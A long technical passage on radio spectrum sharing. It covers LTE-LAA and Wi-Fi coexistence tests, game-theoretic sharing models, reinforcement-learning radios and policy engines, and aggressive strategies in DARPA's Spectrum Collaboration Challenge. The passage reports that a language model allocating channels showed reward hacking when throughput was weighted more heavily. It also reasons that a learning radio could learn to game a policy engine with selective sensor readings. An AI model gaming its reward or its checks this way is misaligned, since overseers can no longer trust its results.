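*Revisiting LTE LAA* (2019) describes a laboratory test in which Wi-Fi's throughput alongside LTE depended on how the LTE side set its waiting times and transmission lengths. The Wi-Fi station received 67 Mbit/s on its own, so an equal share would have been 33.5 Mbit/s. LAA has different settings for different kinds of traffic, and the three compared here all involve listening before transmitting. With one, Wi-Fi got almost exactly its equal share. With another, which cut LAA's longest transmission to about a third, Wi-Fi got 60% more than its share. With the last, Wi-Fi got 22% less than its share, because LAA waited only 2.5 slots on average before transmitting and Wi-Fi waited 10.5.

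Sathya, Rochman and Ghosh measured a commercial network instead. AT&T had mounted an LAA base station on a pole near the University of Chicago bookstore. The researchers put three Wi-Fi access points behind windows facing it, on the same channels, and used five phones outside to download data and video. They compared how Wi-Fi performed when all five phones used it with how it performed when four did and the fifth used LAA.

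When the phones were 27 metres from the access points and 66 metres from the base station, Wi-Fi throughput per phone fell by as much as 97%. Midway between the two, the largest fall was 90%. LAA lost about 35% of the throughput it had with the channels to itself. When the phones were spread over all three access points, Wi-Fi still lost up to 85% and LAA lost 14%. Live video streaming over Wi-Fi did not suffer, because LAA moved its own live streams to AT&T's licensed frequencies.

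These are the worst results from one site, and LAA rarely has only one customer, but the cause is general. The strongest Wi-Fi signal reached the base station at −77 dBm, below the −72 dBm at which LAA defers. The strongest LAA signal reached an access point at −84 dBm, far below Wi-Fi's threshold of −62 dBm. Each side followed its rule, found the channel free and transmitted over the other. The phones between them received both signals. This is the hidden node problem again. Wi-Fi devices usually address it by reserving the channel with short messages that other Wi-Fi devices in range obey, but this failed because an LAA base station cannot decode those messages.

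In less extreme cases, the thresholds also leave a wide range of signal levels at which Wi-Fi and LAA don't take turns. Two Wi-Fi access points that receive each other at −75 dBm would take turns, but a Wi-Fi access point and an LAA base station at that level both transmit. At −68 dBm, the base station defers and the access point does not, so LAA is at a disadvantage.

*Analytical Modeling of Wi-Fi and LTE-LAA Coexistence* (2018) cites simulations in which both systems carried more data if each deferred to the other at −82 dBm. In Chicago, a common threshold might have reversed the imbalance. The base station received the three access points' signals at −77, −80 and −81 dBm, so it would have deferred to all of them, but its own signal was too faint at the access points for any of them to defer to it. A common threshold treats devices equally only if they transmit at similar power and detect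 signals equally well.

### When self-interest is enough

Could selfish systems share a band well if nobody checked whether they followed the rules? Etkin, Parekh and Tse (2007), in *Spectrum Sharing for Unlicensed Bands*, took up this question partly because radios controlled by software are hard to certify and easy to alter. In their model, each system is a transmitter with its own receiver. It has limited power, which it can spread over the band as it likes, and it treats other systems' signals as noise. If everyone spreads power evenly, its data rate for each hertz of the band is

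R = log₂(1 + P / (N + I))

Here P is the strength of its own signal at its receiver, N is the noise and I is the interference from the others.

Suppose two systems each receive their own signal at 100 times the noise and the other's at 25 times the noise. If both spread across the whole band, each gets log₂(1 + 100/26), or about 2.28 bits per second per hertz. If each takes half the band and concentrates its power there, each gets ½ log₂(1 + 200), or about 3.83, two thirds more.

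Either system could do even better by also using the other's half of the band. Etkin and colleagues prove that if such systems choose only once and interfere with each other this weakly, the only equilibrium is for both to spread over the whole band. The stronger the signals, the more both systems lose compared with keeping to their own halves.

If the same systems meet repeatedly, each can deter the other from cheating by threatening to retaliate. Each keeps to its own half of the band as long as the other has done so in every earlier round, and after any breach it spreads across the whole band permanently. In the example, a system that invades the other's half gets about 4.14 for one round and 2.28 in every round after that. A system gains by cheating only if it gives each round less than about a sixth of the weight it gives the one before.

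Etkin and colleagues show that sufficiently patient systems can sustain any feasible division of the band that gives each of them more than it would get if they all spread their power across the whole band. They also prove that no equilibrium gives a system less than that. A regulator or standards body can choose a fair and efficient division within those limits, and no system would then gain by departing from it.

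The result assumes that the systems expect to interact indefinitely, can see after each round what the others did, and know how strongly every transmitter reaches every receiver. Because a system might misreport its measurements, Etkin and colleagues design checks, such as a test message that a receiver can decode only if its reception is as good as it reported. Wi-Fi and LTE on a city street are far from meeting these assumptions. Phones come and go, the two technologies cannot read each other's signals, and neither can punish the other over the air. Wi-Fi's supporters did put pressure on LTE-U's developers, but they did so in negotiations and at the FCC.

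### A bystander that cannot retaliate

The threat is weaker when the systems are unequal, because a system that barely receives the other's signal can't be harmed much by it. In the paper's two-system examples, selfish behavior cut one system's rate to as little as half its fair rate when its signal was ten times the noise, but only in very lopsided cases.

In the extreme case, the second system cannot interfere with the first at all. In the example above, the first system would then get log₂(1 + 100), or 6.66, by using the whole band and 3.83 by keeping to its half. The second system cannot reduce the 6.66, so the mechanism that protects equals does not protect this bystander. However patient the first system is, it gains nothing by giving up any of the band. The second gets at most 2.28, compared with 3.83 under a fair split.

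Other newcomers could in theory retaliate on behalf of a receiver that never transmits. Suppose two systems that can interfere with each other agree to use 45% of the band each and leave the last tenth to the receiver. Each gets 3.51, still well above the 2.28 it would get if both spread over the whole band, so patient systems could sustain the agreement by threatening to spread out after a breach. But both would do better by splitting the last tenth between them, so a regulator would have to impose the reserved share. The systems would also have to watch for breaches that do them no harm, and carrying out the threat would interfere with the receiver they were meant to protect.

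Listen-before-talk has a similar limit. It lets similar devices share a channel without a register or coordinator because every device transmits, receives the others about as well as they receive it, and loses data in a collision. A radio telescope never transmits, so devices can't hear it, and they lose nothing by interfering with it. In the 1990s, the FCC's data rule for 2390–2400 MHz protected space research at the Arecibo observatory in Puerto Rico with a flat ban on using the devices it covered in aircraft in flight, rather than relying on listening.

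## Radios that learn: penalties in the reward and limits outside it

Wi-Fi devices, television-band devices and 3.5 GHz base stations follow rules that people wrote in advance. Researchers have also trained radios to find their own rules by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a score for each and shifts towards those that score well. Such a program will avoid a primary user only if doing so raises its score, or if something outside the program forces it to.

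### What the radio observes, does and earns

Elliott, Metcalf and Habibi (2026), in *Multi-Agent Spectrum Sharing*, trained simulated radars to share a band 100 MHz wide. The radars are the secondary users, and the primary users are whoever already transmits in the band. Each radar divides the band into 1,024 slices. About every 10 microseconds, it records which slices contain signals, but it cannot tell who sent them. Every 205 microseconds, it chooses a centre frequency and a width, sends one pulse that lasts a twentieth of that time, listens for the rest, and then receives its reward.

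A designer can protect the primary user in three ways. A penalty subtracts from the reward for each collision. A constraint sets a maximum collision rate that the program must stay within while it maximizes the reward. A policy engine, separate from the learning program, blocks forbidden transmissions regardless of the reward they would bring.

### A price for each collision

Elliott and colleagues chose the penalty. With their weights, and with bandwidth in megahertz, the reward for one cycle is

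R = C − 30.3 K − 1.01 L − 0.5 (b + f)

C is the part of the pulse's bandwidth that is free of other signals, and K is the part that collides with one. L adds up the overlap with other users during the 19 listening intervals. The last term, b + f, measures how far the pulse's width and centre frequency depart from their recent averages. It is there because a radar measures speed by comparing successive pulses, and changes between them distort the result.

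The penalty for a collision is about 30 times the reward for the same amount of clean bandwidth, but it may still not prevent one. Suppose a wireless microphone occupies 0.2 MHz, with 40 MHz free on one side and 20 MHz free on the other. The radar can stay in the larger gap or spread its pulse across both gaps and the microphone. If it keeps the same settings from pulse to pulse, the last term is zero.

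| | Larger gap only | Both gaps and the microphone |
|---|---|---|
| Clean bandwidth | 40 | 60 |
| Collision during the pulse | 0 | −6.1 |
| Overlap while listening | 0 | −3.8 |
| Reward | 40 | 50.1 |

The radar gets a higher reward by transmitting over the microphone. In this example, the penalty weight would have to be about 61 before avoiding the microphone gave a higher reward, and a narrower signal or a larger second gap would again favor the collision. Because the penalty depends on bandwidth, hitting a narrow signal is penalized least, even though a pulse that covers a microphone's 0.2 MHz covers its whole signal.

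Raising the weight can also make the radar too cautious. If the radar is unsure whether a channel is free, a weight of 30.3 makes transmitting worthwhile when the chance of a collision is below about 3.2%, ignoring the smaller terms. A weight of 1,000 lowers that threshold to 0.1%. Few detectors are that reliable, so the radar would do best to stay silent nearly all the time.

The radar loses the same number of points per megahertz of collision whether it collides with a primary user or another learning radar, so the penalty does not reflect the primary user's priority. In the model described in *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic with Harmonic Annealing Pruning for Dynamic Spectrum Access Systems* (2025), a radio can at least tell a primary user from another radio. If it tries a channel occupied by a primary user, it observes a value of −2 instead of the usual report on whether it collided with another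 radio.

### How often the learning radars collided

Elliott and colleagues tested several learning methods on recordings from two campus buildings and on simulated traffic. They compared these methods with a simple sense-and-avoid rule, which looks at the latest snapshot of the band and transmits in the widest gap. The table gives the average colliding bandwidth in MHz for this rule and for M-FOS, their own learning method, in four of the five data sets.

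| Data | Rule, alone | M-FOS, alone | Rule, group of three | M-FOS, group of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research centre, 2.4–2.5 GHz | 0.22 | 0.41 | 40.7 | 2.0 |
| Research centre, 2.59–2.69 GHz | 0.23 | 2.16 | 32.2 | 1.2 |
| Student union, 2.4–2.5 GHz | 0.27 | 1.04 | 14.9 | 1.1 |
| Simulated traffic | 0.68 | 0.86 | 45.1 | 0.4 |

A radar working alone can collide only with primary users, although the scoring also counts any transmission outside the 100 MHz band as a collision. In these solo tests, the simple rule collided less than every learning method in four of the five data sets, even though it used three to six times as much bandwidth as M-FOS. In the first recording, 0.35% of the bandwidth the simple rule used was in collision, compared with 2.4% for M-FOS.

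All the learning methods also had a negative average reward in every solo test. By the paper's formula, a radar that never transmitted would have scored higher, at zero. The designers prevented this by requiring each learner to use at least about 10 MHz in every pulse.

In groups of three, the simple rule did far worse. Each radar is silent for 19 of every 20 intervals, so its frequencies look free to the others between pulses. The scoring still treats those frequencies as reserved and counts any radar that moves into them as colliding. The learners picked up this pattern from experience, and the M-FOS radars mostly narrowed their bandwidth to the 10 MHz minimum. A rule that remembered the last 20 snapshots might have avoided many of the same collisions, but Elliott and colleagues did not test one. The group figures also combine collisions with primary users and collisions between radars,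 so they do not show which kind the learning reduced.

### Bursty traffic and urgent packets

*Channel-Token Attention for Reliable Dynamic Spectrum Access under Bursty Primary-User Traffic* (Acharya, Padhya and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation in which a central controller assigns 20 channels to four secondary users. Sixty primary devices use the same channels in bursts of very uneven length. The controller observes the last eight time slots on every channel, a rough indication of signal type, and the urgency and delay of each waiting packet. It chooses channels using a transformer, the kind of neural network behind language models.

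The controller earns 3 points for delivering an urgent packet and loses 1.5 for colliding with a primary user. It loses 5 points for an urgent packet that has waited more than ten slots, over three times the penalty for a collision. Even if staying silent scored zero, the controller would gain an average of 0.3 points by sending an urgent packet with a 60% chance of a collision (0.4 × 3 − 0.6 × 1.5 = 0.3).

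The controller cannot choose to stay silent, so its best choice for any one packet is the channel most likely to be free. The size of the penalty hardly affects which channel that is.

The main baseline was a rule that picks the channel with the least traffic over the last eight slots. Another baseline was a smaller neural network trained with the same reward. The table shows how often attempts to send a waiting packet failed.

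| Primary-user traffic | Transformer | Least-busy rule | Smaller network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 6.2% | 6.7% | 12.3% |
| High | 7.7% | 10.9% | 17.6% |
| Extreme | 11.0% | 18.7% | 25.4% |

The transformer and the least-busy rule never give two secondary users the same channel, so all their failures are collisions with primary users. Averaged over the mix of traffic levels, the transformer caused about 8 collisions for every 100 packets delivered and the rule about 11. Both delivered the same amount of traffic because both resent failed packets. Primary users therefore benefited from the learning, and the transformer did better than the rule in all five training runs. But at extreme load the transformer still collided with a primary user in one of every nine attempts, and the simulation gave it perfect readings of which channels had been busy.

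All three traffic levels had also appeared in training, so the results do not show how the controller would behave with unfamiliar traffic. In another experiment, Acharya and colleagues removed the information about signal type by setting that input to zero, a value that never appeared in training, and the controller's success at choosing a free channel fell by 2.89 percentage points. When they removed the same information but kept the input within its usual range, success fell by only 0.35 points, so most of the larger drop came from the unfamiliar value. A new kind of primary user could lower success in a similar way.

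### A cap in place of a price

A regulator is more likely to have a view on the tolerable collision rate than on the right number of points per collision. Reinforcement learning can work from a cap directly. The program maximises its reward subject to a condition such as "collide in at most 5% of transmissions", and a common way to solve this is to let the price of a collision adjust itself:

new price = old price + step × (observed rate − permitted rate)

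The designer no longer has to guess the penalty, which never goes below zero. With a penalty of 30, a step size of 100 and a cap of 5%, an observed rate of 9% raises the penalty to 34, and a rate of 3% lowers it to 28.

The cap still applies to an average. The program can exceed it while the penalty is still adjusting, and afterwards the full 5% can fall on one user. The program also gains nothing by staying below the cap, as Zhao and Sadler found for radios that do not learn. *Enabling Safety-Critical Wireless Communications via Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore combines an adjustable penalty with limits on which actions the program may select, aiming to meet the safety requirements both during and after learning. The method is for wireless networks in general and does not deal specifically with primary users.

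Penalties for collisions and limits on them both depend on someone counting the collisions. A simulator records every collision, but a real radio usually cannot tell when it has disrupted reception at a television set. Its reward therefore doesn't reflect the harm, and training may even strengthen the behaviour that caused it.

### Harm done while learning

A program that learns by trial and error has to make mistakes to learn their consequences. In a simulator, a collision only changes a number, but on a live band it can interrupt a call or obscure part of a radar display.

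DQN, one of the standard methods that Elliott and colleagues tested, starts by choosing entirely at random and reduces the random share to 5% as it learns. If a radar sending nearly 4,900 pulses a second kept learning with 5% of its choices random, it would send about 240 random pulses a second, each roughly 10 to 16 MHz wide. The published collision figures don't include the effect of random pulses, because the researchers switched off random choices during the tests.

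The obvious remedy is to train radios away from other radios. Radars that first trained alone did much better than untrained ones when they joined a group. In one case, the average reward at the start was −8, compared with −28 for an untrained radar using the same method. Acharya and colleagues first had their controller imitate the least-busy rule for 20,000 steps to avoid a long initial period of random collisions. They did not run a version without this step, so its effect is unknown.

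Simulated traffic contains only the patterns its designers thought of. Recordings are more realistic, but short ones capture little variety. The longest recording Elliott and colleagues used covers about 42 seconds. They held back a fifth of each recording for testing, so the test traffic came from the same building and band as the training traffic.

Recorded users also cannot react to the radar. When the radar collides with recorded Wi-Fi traffic, the traffic continues unchanged and the radar is penalised for every further collision. Real Wi-Fi devices would back off after losing packets. The radar would then find the channel emptier after intruding on it, and could learn that intruding clears the channel. Elliott and colleagues acknowledge that replayed recordings leave out such reactions and call their results a step towards live tests.

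Designers can also freeze the program before releasing the radio. This ends the random choices and gives a laboratory a fixed program to test, but the radio then cannot adapt to a primary user that arrives later. If the radio keeps learning after release, it will no longer be running the program the laboratory tested.

### A component that can refuse

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) took a different approach in its neXt Generation (XG) programme. Regulators would still decide what radios may do, but they would publish the rules in machine-readable form. Aviation Today's *Policy Controlled Radio Making Room in the Spectrum* (2005) dates the programme's launch to 2002 and names Lockheed Martin, Raytheon and a start-up, Shared Spectrum Company, as the main radio designers.

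For the programme's third phase, the research institute SRI International designed a policy language and the engine that applies it. *Policy-Based Cognitive Radios* (Wilkins, Denker and colleagues, 2006) divides the radio's software into a strategy component and a policy engine. The strategy component uses sensor data to look for opportunities to transmit. Before each transmission, it must send a request to the policy engine, which can approve the request, refuse it or return conditions that would make it acceptable.

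Rules in this language can depend on frequency, time, place, the radio's owner or what its sensors detect. One of the paper's examples allows a transmission of up to 10 milliwatts if the strongest signal the radio has sensed is at most −80 dBm. If the strategy component requests a channel without stating its power or supplying a reading, the engine returns both conditions. If the component then takes a reading of −92 dBm, sets its power to 10 milliwatts and resubmits the request, the engine approves it.

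The radio may not transmit without the engine's approval. If its strategy component cannot interpret a new rule, the radio cannot meet the rule's conditions and loses a chance to transmit. This is safer for the primary user than if the radio ignored rules it could not interpret. Wilkins and colleagues also expected certification to become simpler. A laboratory could approve the engine and each set of rules once, for all radios, and then check only that each radio follows the engine's replies. In principle, the strategy component could be a learning program that nobody fully understands.

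*LLM-Driven Large-Scale Spectrum Access* (Yang, Gao and Zhang, 2026) applies a similar division to a language model that assigns channels to hundreds of users at once. After the model produces its list, an ordinary program removes any assignment to a channel marked as occupied by a primary user, settles conflicts between secondary users and moves the users who lose out to free channels. This step matters for some models. With 1,000 registered users, 22% of the lists from one version broke a rule or could not be read, while the version built on a code-writing model made no such errors.

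Yang and colleagues switched the correction off during training so that the model lost reward for its own violations and did not learn to rely on being corrected. When they doubled the reward's weight on throughput, they saw signs of reward hacking, in which a program raises its score without doing the job better.

The proof that the corrected list avoids primary users assumes that the record of occupied channels is correct and that there are enough free channels for everyone. The model also takes more than seven seconds to produce a list. A primary user that starts transmitting during that time is unprotected unless the system updates its record before the final check.

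### Vans at Fort A.P. Hill

Shared Spectrum demonstrated its XG radios to more than a hundred officials in August 2006 at an army base in Virginia. Staff drove six of the radios in vans past pairs of military radios. They had placed the military receivers at the edge of coverage, where one or two decibels of extra noise would cause errors. DARPA required the XG radios to leave a frequency within half a second after another user appeared on it.

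On the first drive, the XG radios stayed on fixed frequencies and interfered, as the engineers intended. On the next drive, they sensed the band and changed frequency, and errors on the military links usually rose only slightly or not at all. A few times, the XG networks did not behave as the engineers had predicted. Some gullies on the route were 10 to 13 metres deep and blocked enough of the signal to cause the hidden node problem.

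In each test pair, one military radio only transmitted and the other only received, so an XG radio could be driven close to a receiver that gave off no signal to detect. Shared Spectrum argued that this made the results look worse than in normal use, when both radios transmit. That argument is reasonable for two-way radios but not for television sets or radio telescopes, which only receive.

The demonstration mainly tested sensing. Its most important policy was a list of six permitted frequencies, which staff typed into each radio. Interference Technology's *Company Successfully Demonstrates Enhanced Frequency Agile Military Radios* describes a later test at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona, where the company ran its software on several kinds of hardware, including radios the military already used.

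### Keeping the limit in place

A software policy engine protects nobody if the radio's owner can replace it. The FCC's rules for software-defined radios, adopted in 2001 and revised in 2005, cover radios whose frequency range, signal type or maximum power can be changed by software alone. Manufacturers must ensure that these radios accept only approved software, for example by checking a digital signature, and must explain their method when they apply for certification. Before installing a new version that would take a radio outside its approved limits, the manufacturer must submit test results and get the FCC's agreement. In 2007 the FCC added that a manufacturer relying entirely on open-source software for security would find it hard to show that its radio was secure.

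These rules cover changes that somebody installs. A radio that keeps learning changes its behaviour without new software, and it can get worse at avoiding primary users while its frequency, power and signal type stay within the approved limits. A fixed policy engine would still block anything its rules forbid.

The engine's policies also need protection. In SRI's design, the strategy component can send the engine messages that add or remove policies, so the engine must check that each change comes from a regulator or another authorised source. Otherwise, a learning program could get permission by deleting the policy that blocked it.

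Nika, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Practical Spectrum Permits*, doubt that any control inside the device will hold, because attackers can modify the software and designers will have to keep responding. They propose that authorised radios embed a changing code in their signals, which patrolling devices can check without reading the data. Each code is valid for one period, and nobody can work out the next code from earlier ones. The patrols would find radios that have no permission to transmit, but would miss an authorised radio that fails to detect a primary user, because its code is valid.

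### When the evidence is wrong

The most serious objection to a policy engine is that it can only check the facts it receives. In the hidden-node example from the first section, the radio measured the television signal at −100 dBm. That reading satisfies a rule that requires less than −80 dBm, so the engine would approve the transmission that made the household lose its channel.

Another weakness of SRI's design is that the strategy component supplies the facts about the current situation, including the sensor readings, even though it gains when a request is approved. It has to supply them because the engine keeps no memory between requests. Wilkins and colleagues designed the engine this way because they thought regulators might find one with a memory nearly impossible to verify.

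The sample rule for sensing is satisfied if at least one reading in the request is low enough. Suppose a detector misses an occupied channel 10% of the time. If the radio takes ten independent readings of an occupied channel and submits only the lowest, it will pass about 65% of the time. A learning program rewarded for traffic could learn, without being programmed to, that taking more readings leads to more approvals.

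Closing this gap would make the engine more complicated. The sensors could send signed and dated readings straight to the engine, and the rule could require every recent reading to be low. The engine would then have to check which readings are recent and whether any are missing. It would also need memory to cap collisions over time, and information about other radios to limit aggregate interference. At 3.5 GHz, separate coastal sensors and a coordinator do this work, so a base station does not control the evidence.

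Military engineers have treated sensing as part of obeying a policy. *Testing of Policy-Based Dynamic Spectrum Access Radios*, presented by Boksiner, Chang and colleagues in 2010, gives a test plan that checks whether a radio follows its rules on frequency, place and time, whether its detector measures signal levels accurately, and whether several radios together can find a hidden node. They add that the time a radio takes to abandon a channel needs a test independent of the manufacturer. The 5 GHz radar detectors that passed certification and then failed in San Juan show why the signals in such a test have to resemble real ones.

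A collision that nobody detects has no effect on the learning program under either a penalty or a cap, so bad sensing is not a reason to prefer one over the other. A policy engine can still enforce rules that need no sensing, such as a power limit or a ban on certain frequencies near a radio telescope, though the ban only works if the radio knows its location.

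## The DARPA contest between autonomous radio networks

A radio that interferes with someone's reception usually gets no feedback about it. Between 2016 and 2019 DARPA ran a contest, the Spectrum Collaboration Challenge, in which protected receivers measured the interference reaching them and reported it to the radios. The competing networks could also exchange messages about which channels they were about to use. DARPA wanted to test whether autonomous networks with this information could divide a band among themselves within seconds, without fixed shares or a central coordinator like the one at 3.5 GHz.

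### Fifty radios and a side channel

In the final tournament, five teams operated in one band in each match, each with a network of ten radios. The teams wrote their own software and did not know how their rivals' software worked. The radios were part of the Colosseum, a machine in which cables, rather than the air, carried signals from 128 radios to an emulator. The emulator weakened, delayed and mixed the signals as a real landscape would. Kurien (2018) explains in *DARPA SC2 Spectrum Collaboration Challenge* that the designers traced how radio waves would travel around a modelled site. The emulator updated the paths a thousand times a second as the radios' simulated positions changed.

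The settings included a wildfire, a crowded shopping area and squads of soldiers walking through Austin, Texas. RCR Wireless' *DARPA’s Spectrum Collaboration Challenge* calls one setting the "trash compactor" because the band shrank from 20 MHz to 10 and then to 5. Each network had to deliver calls, videos and files, each with a required speed or deadline.

One radio in each network was also wired to a side channel, where the teams exchanged messages in a common format called the collaboration language. They had to announce the blocks of time and frequency they planned to use. They also reported where their radios were and how well they were scoring. The learning radars that Elliott and colleagues trained had no such channel and could observe only the signals in the band.

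Kurien explains why sensing alone would not be enough. An obstacle can shield network A from interference while A drowns out a receiver in network B. This is the hidden node problem again, and B can solve it by reporting the interference to A. But networks that are far apart lose capacity if they avoid each other's channels. Several scenarios moved the networks from one situation to the other to test whether they would adapt.

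### A score that depends on the weakest team

DARPA scored each match second by second. A network earned points for a call or video only after meeting its requirements for a set time, which was ten seconds in one version of the Austin scenario. One missed second restarted the count, so a team could lose more than ten seconds of points to a short burst of interference.

The organisers also set a threshold score. While any of the five teams was below it, every team received the lowest team's score. Otherwise, each team received its own score. The table shows an invented example with a threshold of 60.

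| | A | B | C | D | E | Score A receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A uses every channel it can | 90 | 80 | 75 | 70 | 40 | 40 |
| A leaves some channels to E | 76 | 80 | 75 | 70 | 62 | 76 |
| A takes one of them back | 82 | 80 | 75 | 70 | 59 | 59 |

A nearly doubles its score by delivering less of its own traffic. If it then takes back one channel too many, it loses 17 points. A strong team therefore benefits directly from helping a weak one, but only up to the threshold, so A gains nothing by raising E from 62 to 75.

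*Jammers, wildfires and malls* (Hill, 2018) describes a qualifying event with 15 teams. Each network first worked within a fixed share of 5 MHz, which gave it a baseline. DARPA then removed the divisions. To win, a team had to beat its own baseline in a match where the other four networks also beat theirs. Each team had five attempts, and only six of the 15 succeeded.

A later experiment shows what a shared score can achieve when everyone cooperates. In *A Deep Q-Learning Dynamic Spectrum Sharing Experiment*, Shea and Wong put five networks in the Austin scenario and set the threshold at the highest possible score, so that every network always received the lowest score among the five. The networks averaged 11,313 points with a fixed share of four channels each, and 16,751, or 48% more, when a learning program in each network chose the number of channels. The programs usually chose five channels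 each, although there were only 20 in all. This worked because the two networks furthest apart could use the same five channels without disturbing each other. But all five networks used the same radios and program, and none could gain by harming another.

### Why the final round rewarded aggression

Ten teams reached the championship in Los Angeles in October 2019. According to DARPA (2019), five rounds eliminated one team each, and the remaining five played a final round for points based on their rank. GatorWings, from the University of Florida, won by one point and received $2 million. MarmotE, from Vanderbilt University, came second, and Zylinium, a three-person start-up, came third.

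Embedded Intelligence Research's *Deep Learning Collaborative Radios* (2020), Zylinium's final report, explains how the last round changed the incentives. In the earlier rounds, each team's match scores were added up, so a team that dragged its match down to a low shared score fell behind teams in other matches. In the last round, all five remaining teams played in every match and only their rank counted. If one team jammed the others until someone fell below the threshold, all five got the same score and the match was a draw. A team that held back risked a low rank.

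In the second row of the table, team D is fourth. If D interferes with E until E drops below 60, D moves from fourth place into a five-way tie. In an earlier round, D would have lost at least 10 points by doing the same thing.

*Deep Learning for Frame Error Prediction using a DARPA Spectrum Collaboration Challenge* (2020), by another competitor, says that no team could win simply by being greedy. This was true even in the last round, because a team could finish ahead of the others only if all five teams reached the threshold. Each team therefore had a reason to protect the weakest one, unless it expected to lose the match.

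Zylinium's report calls the contest fair and mainly blames the team's own failure to realise how aggressive its rivals would be, even though the team had a motive to blame the scoring for its defeat. The account from the winning team, GatorWings, supports Zylinium's view of the incentives. Shea, in *Dynamic Spectrum Sharing*, lists "channels to jam" among the things GatorWings' radios could adapt, and concludes that "Reward structure drives spectrum sharing behaviors". DARPA's programme manager, Paul Tilghman, instead credited the top three teams with "skillfully collaborating".

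### One network's rules for taking more

Zylinium designed its network to use as little spectrum as possible, even if that meant a lower score when greedier teams were present. Late in the contest, practice matches convinced the team that this design would put it at a disadvantage, so it added aggressive modes. One coordinating radio checked the scores every second to control these modes.

| Condition | Response |
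|---|---|
| The lowest team's score is above 75% of the threshold | Use far more spectrum |
| Zylinium still scores less than 80% of what it expects | Let several radios transmit at once, each with more power |
| The lowest team's score falls below 75% of the threshold | Step down one level every three seconds |
| Zylinium itself has the lowest score | Go straight to the most aggressive level |

One team in the DARPA contest took more spectrum than it thought it needed, to disrupt other teams. Its radios could fill the extra spectrum with redundant error-correcting data. Peha had warned in 2000 that devices in shared bands could gain from such padding.

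In its normal mode, the network took every team's channel requests into account. In aggressive mode, it avoided only the channels requested by teams below the threshold. A rival that was doing well could no longer protect a channel by announcing plans to use it.

The 75% trigger is hard to reconcile with the scoring. With a threshold of 60, Zylinium would turn aggressive once the weakest team reached 45, when all five teams were still receiving the weakest team's score. Embedded Intelligence Research doesn't explain the choice. In one practice match in a 20 MHz band, Zylinium's network repeatedly expanded from 7 MHz to 17 MHz when the weakest team's score rose, and shrank back when it fell. The report presents this as proof that the rule was working. It may also mean Zylinium kept lowering the weakest team's score by expanding, but the report does not test that.

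Later in the same match, the weak team stopped reporting its score. Zylinium's network then stopped counting it as part of the match and based its decisions on the remaining teams. The rule therefore protected a struggling network only while that network kept reporting its score.

### Incumbents that could complain

Yim, McKeever and Barcklow (2019), in *Incumbent Radio Systems in the DARPA SC2 Test Bed*, describe the incumbents they helped build for the contest. One type imitated a satellite ground station that only receives. Another imitated a radar, and the designers chose it because of Wi-Fi's failure to protect weather radars at 5 GHz. They wanted to see whether the contestants could do better. (Yim and colleagues also count jammers as incumbents, but the networks had to work around those, not protect them.)

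The ground station announced its channel over the side channel and continually measured the total power it received from the networks. If the total exceeded a limit, the station sent a violation message and the scoring system deducted points. To end the violation, the networks had to bring the total below a stricter limit and keep it there for a set time. For example, if the normal limit were −100 dBm and the stricter one −103 dBm, networks that exceeded the normal limit and then cut their total to −101 dBm would still lose points, even though that level would have been acceptable before the violation.

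The station thus measured the total interference at the receiver, which the coordinator at 3.5 GHz can only calculate. But the networks could not tell from the total which of them had caused it, so each had to decide whether a complaint applied to it.

Zylinium treated every complaint as if its own radios were responsible. When a complaint arrived, the team's coordinating radio signaled the other nine to stop transmitting and limited itself to two short messages a second. Once the violation ended, all ten resumed exactly as before, so if their signals had caused the violation, they could cause it again.

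Another team, SCATTER, allowed for the opposite response. *An AI-based Incumbent Protection System for Collaborative Intelligent Radio Networks*, by Camelo, Mennes and colleagues, describes its design, in which each radio has a neural network that recognises the incumbent's signal. If the incumbent reports interference but the radio is confident that no incumbent signal is present, it may keep transmitting, assuming that another network is causing the interference. This is reasonable if the incumbent is a radar, which transmits and receives along the same path, but it would repeat the hidden node error if the incumbent were a ground station that only receives.

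The reports also helped when sensing failed. If other networks drowned out the radar's signal at a SCATTER radio, the software used the radar's own reports to work out when the radar was active. In tests in the Colosseum, the system predicted where the radar would transmit next with more than 95% accuracy.

Camelo and colleagues argue that this approach scales better than a central coordinator, and that the contest showed networks could share a band while guaranteeing the incumbent's protection. Shea's account contradicts the second claim, describing a match with a vehicle-mounted radar in which, according to GatorWings, another team breached the radar's protection. A single network can cause such a breach even if the other four protect the radar.

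The approach would also require a real incumbent, such as a ground station or radar, to have equipment to measure interference and a connection to report it, although its owner usually gains nothing from sharing the band. An owner who wanted exclusive use of the band might exaggerate the interference. The contest could not test for this because the organisers ran the incumbents.

### Predicting a radar, and a price for its channel

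The radar incumbent did not announce its frequency or its schedule, but it did report interference levels. Networks could use its channel freely whenever it was not transmitting. Zylinium's method of finding the gaps had four steps:

1. The coordinating radio collected the radar's reports. The team had noticed that the reading was exactly −12 dB whenever the radar was off.
2. It compared the series of readings with shifted copies of itself. The shift that gave the best match was the radar's period, which was six seconds in one match.
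3. It divided the period into steps of a tenth of a second and marked each as on or off.
4. It sent the pattern to the other nine radios, which transmitted only in the "off" steps. In that match, these added up to 2.5 of every six seconds.

Zylinium scored all the available points in this match without a violation. The team also ran five copies of its network together in the hardest radar scenario, and all five reached the threshold. But the method depends on the radar keeping a regular schedule, and according to the report, a software fault in the radar sometimes disrupted that schedule. Radios that relied on the old schedule to predict the radar would then transmit at the wrong times.

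The report claims "flawless co-existence" with both types of incumbent, but its evidence for the ground station is weaker than that. In its example, a match between three teams, Zylinium's radios went silent promptly, but only after the total interference had slightly exceeded the station's limit.

Zylinium's way of choosing channels also allowed it to enter the station's channel deliberately. The coordinating radio gave every channel an occupancy figure and picked the channels with the lowest. In simplified form, the figure was

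T = V + S + 3I

Here V is the number of requests from rival teams, weighted by how strongly their signals would arrive, and S is the power that Zylinium's own radios sensed. I is 1 if an incumbent has reserved the channel and 0 if not. An incumbent's reservation therefore counted as much as requests from three rivals.

Distance and sensing aside, if all four rivals in a match requested every channel except the station's, each requested channel would get a figure of 4 and the station's would get 3. Zylinium would then choose the station's channel first. The report says that the network would transmit there if three teams had requested everything else. On a crowded band, the violation message was therefore the station's only protection from Zylinium. Like a collision penalty in a learning program's reward, the weight of 3 discouraged use of the station's channel but did not rule it out.

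### GatorWings drops its learning program

GatorWings also had to decide whose channels to use and how many. The team wrote one set of rules by hand and trained a learning program to make the same decision. In *Reinforcement Learning for Mixed Cooperative/Competitive Dynamic Spectrum Access*, Bowyer, Greene and colleagues compare the two in practice matches against two rivals.

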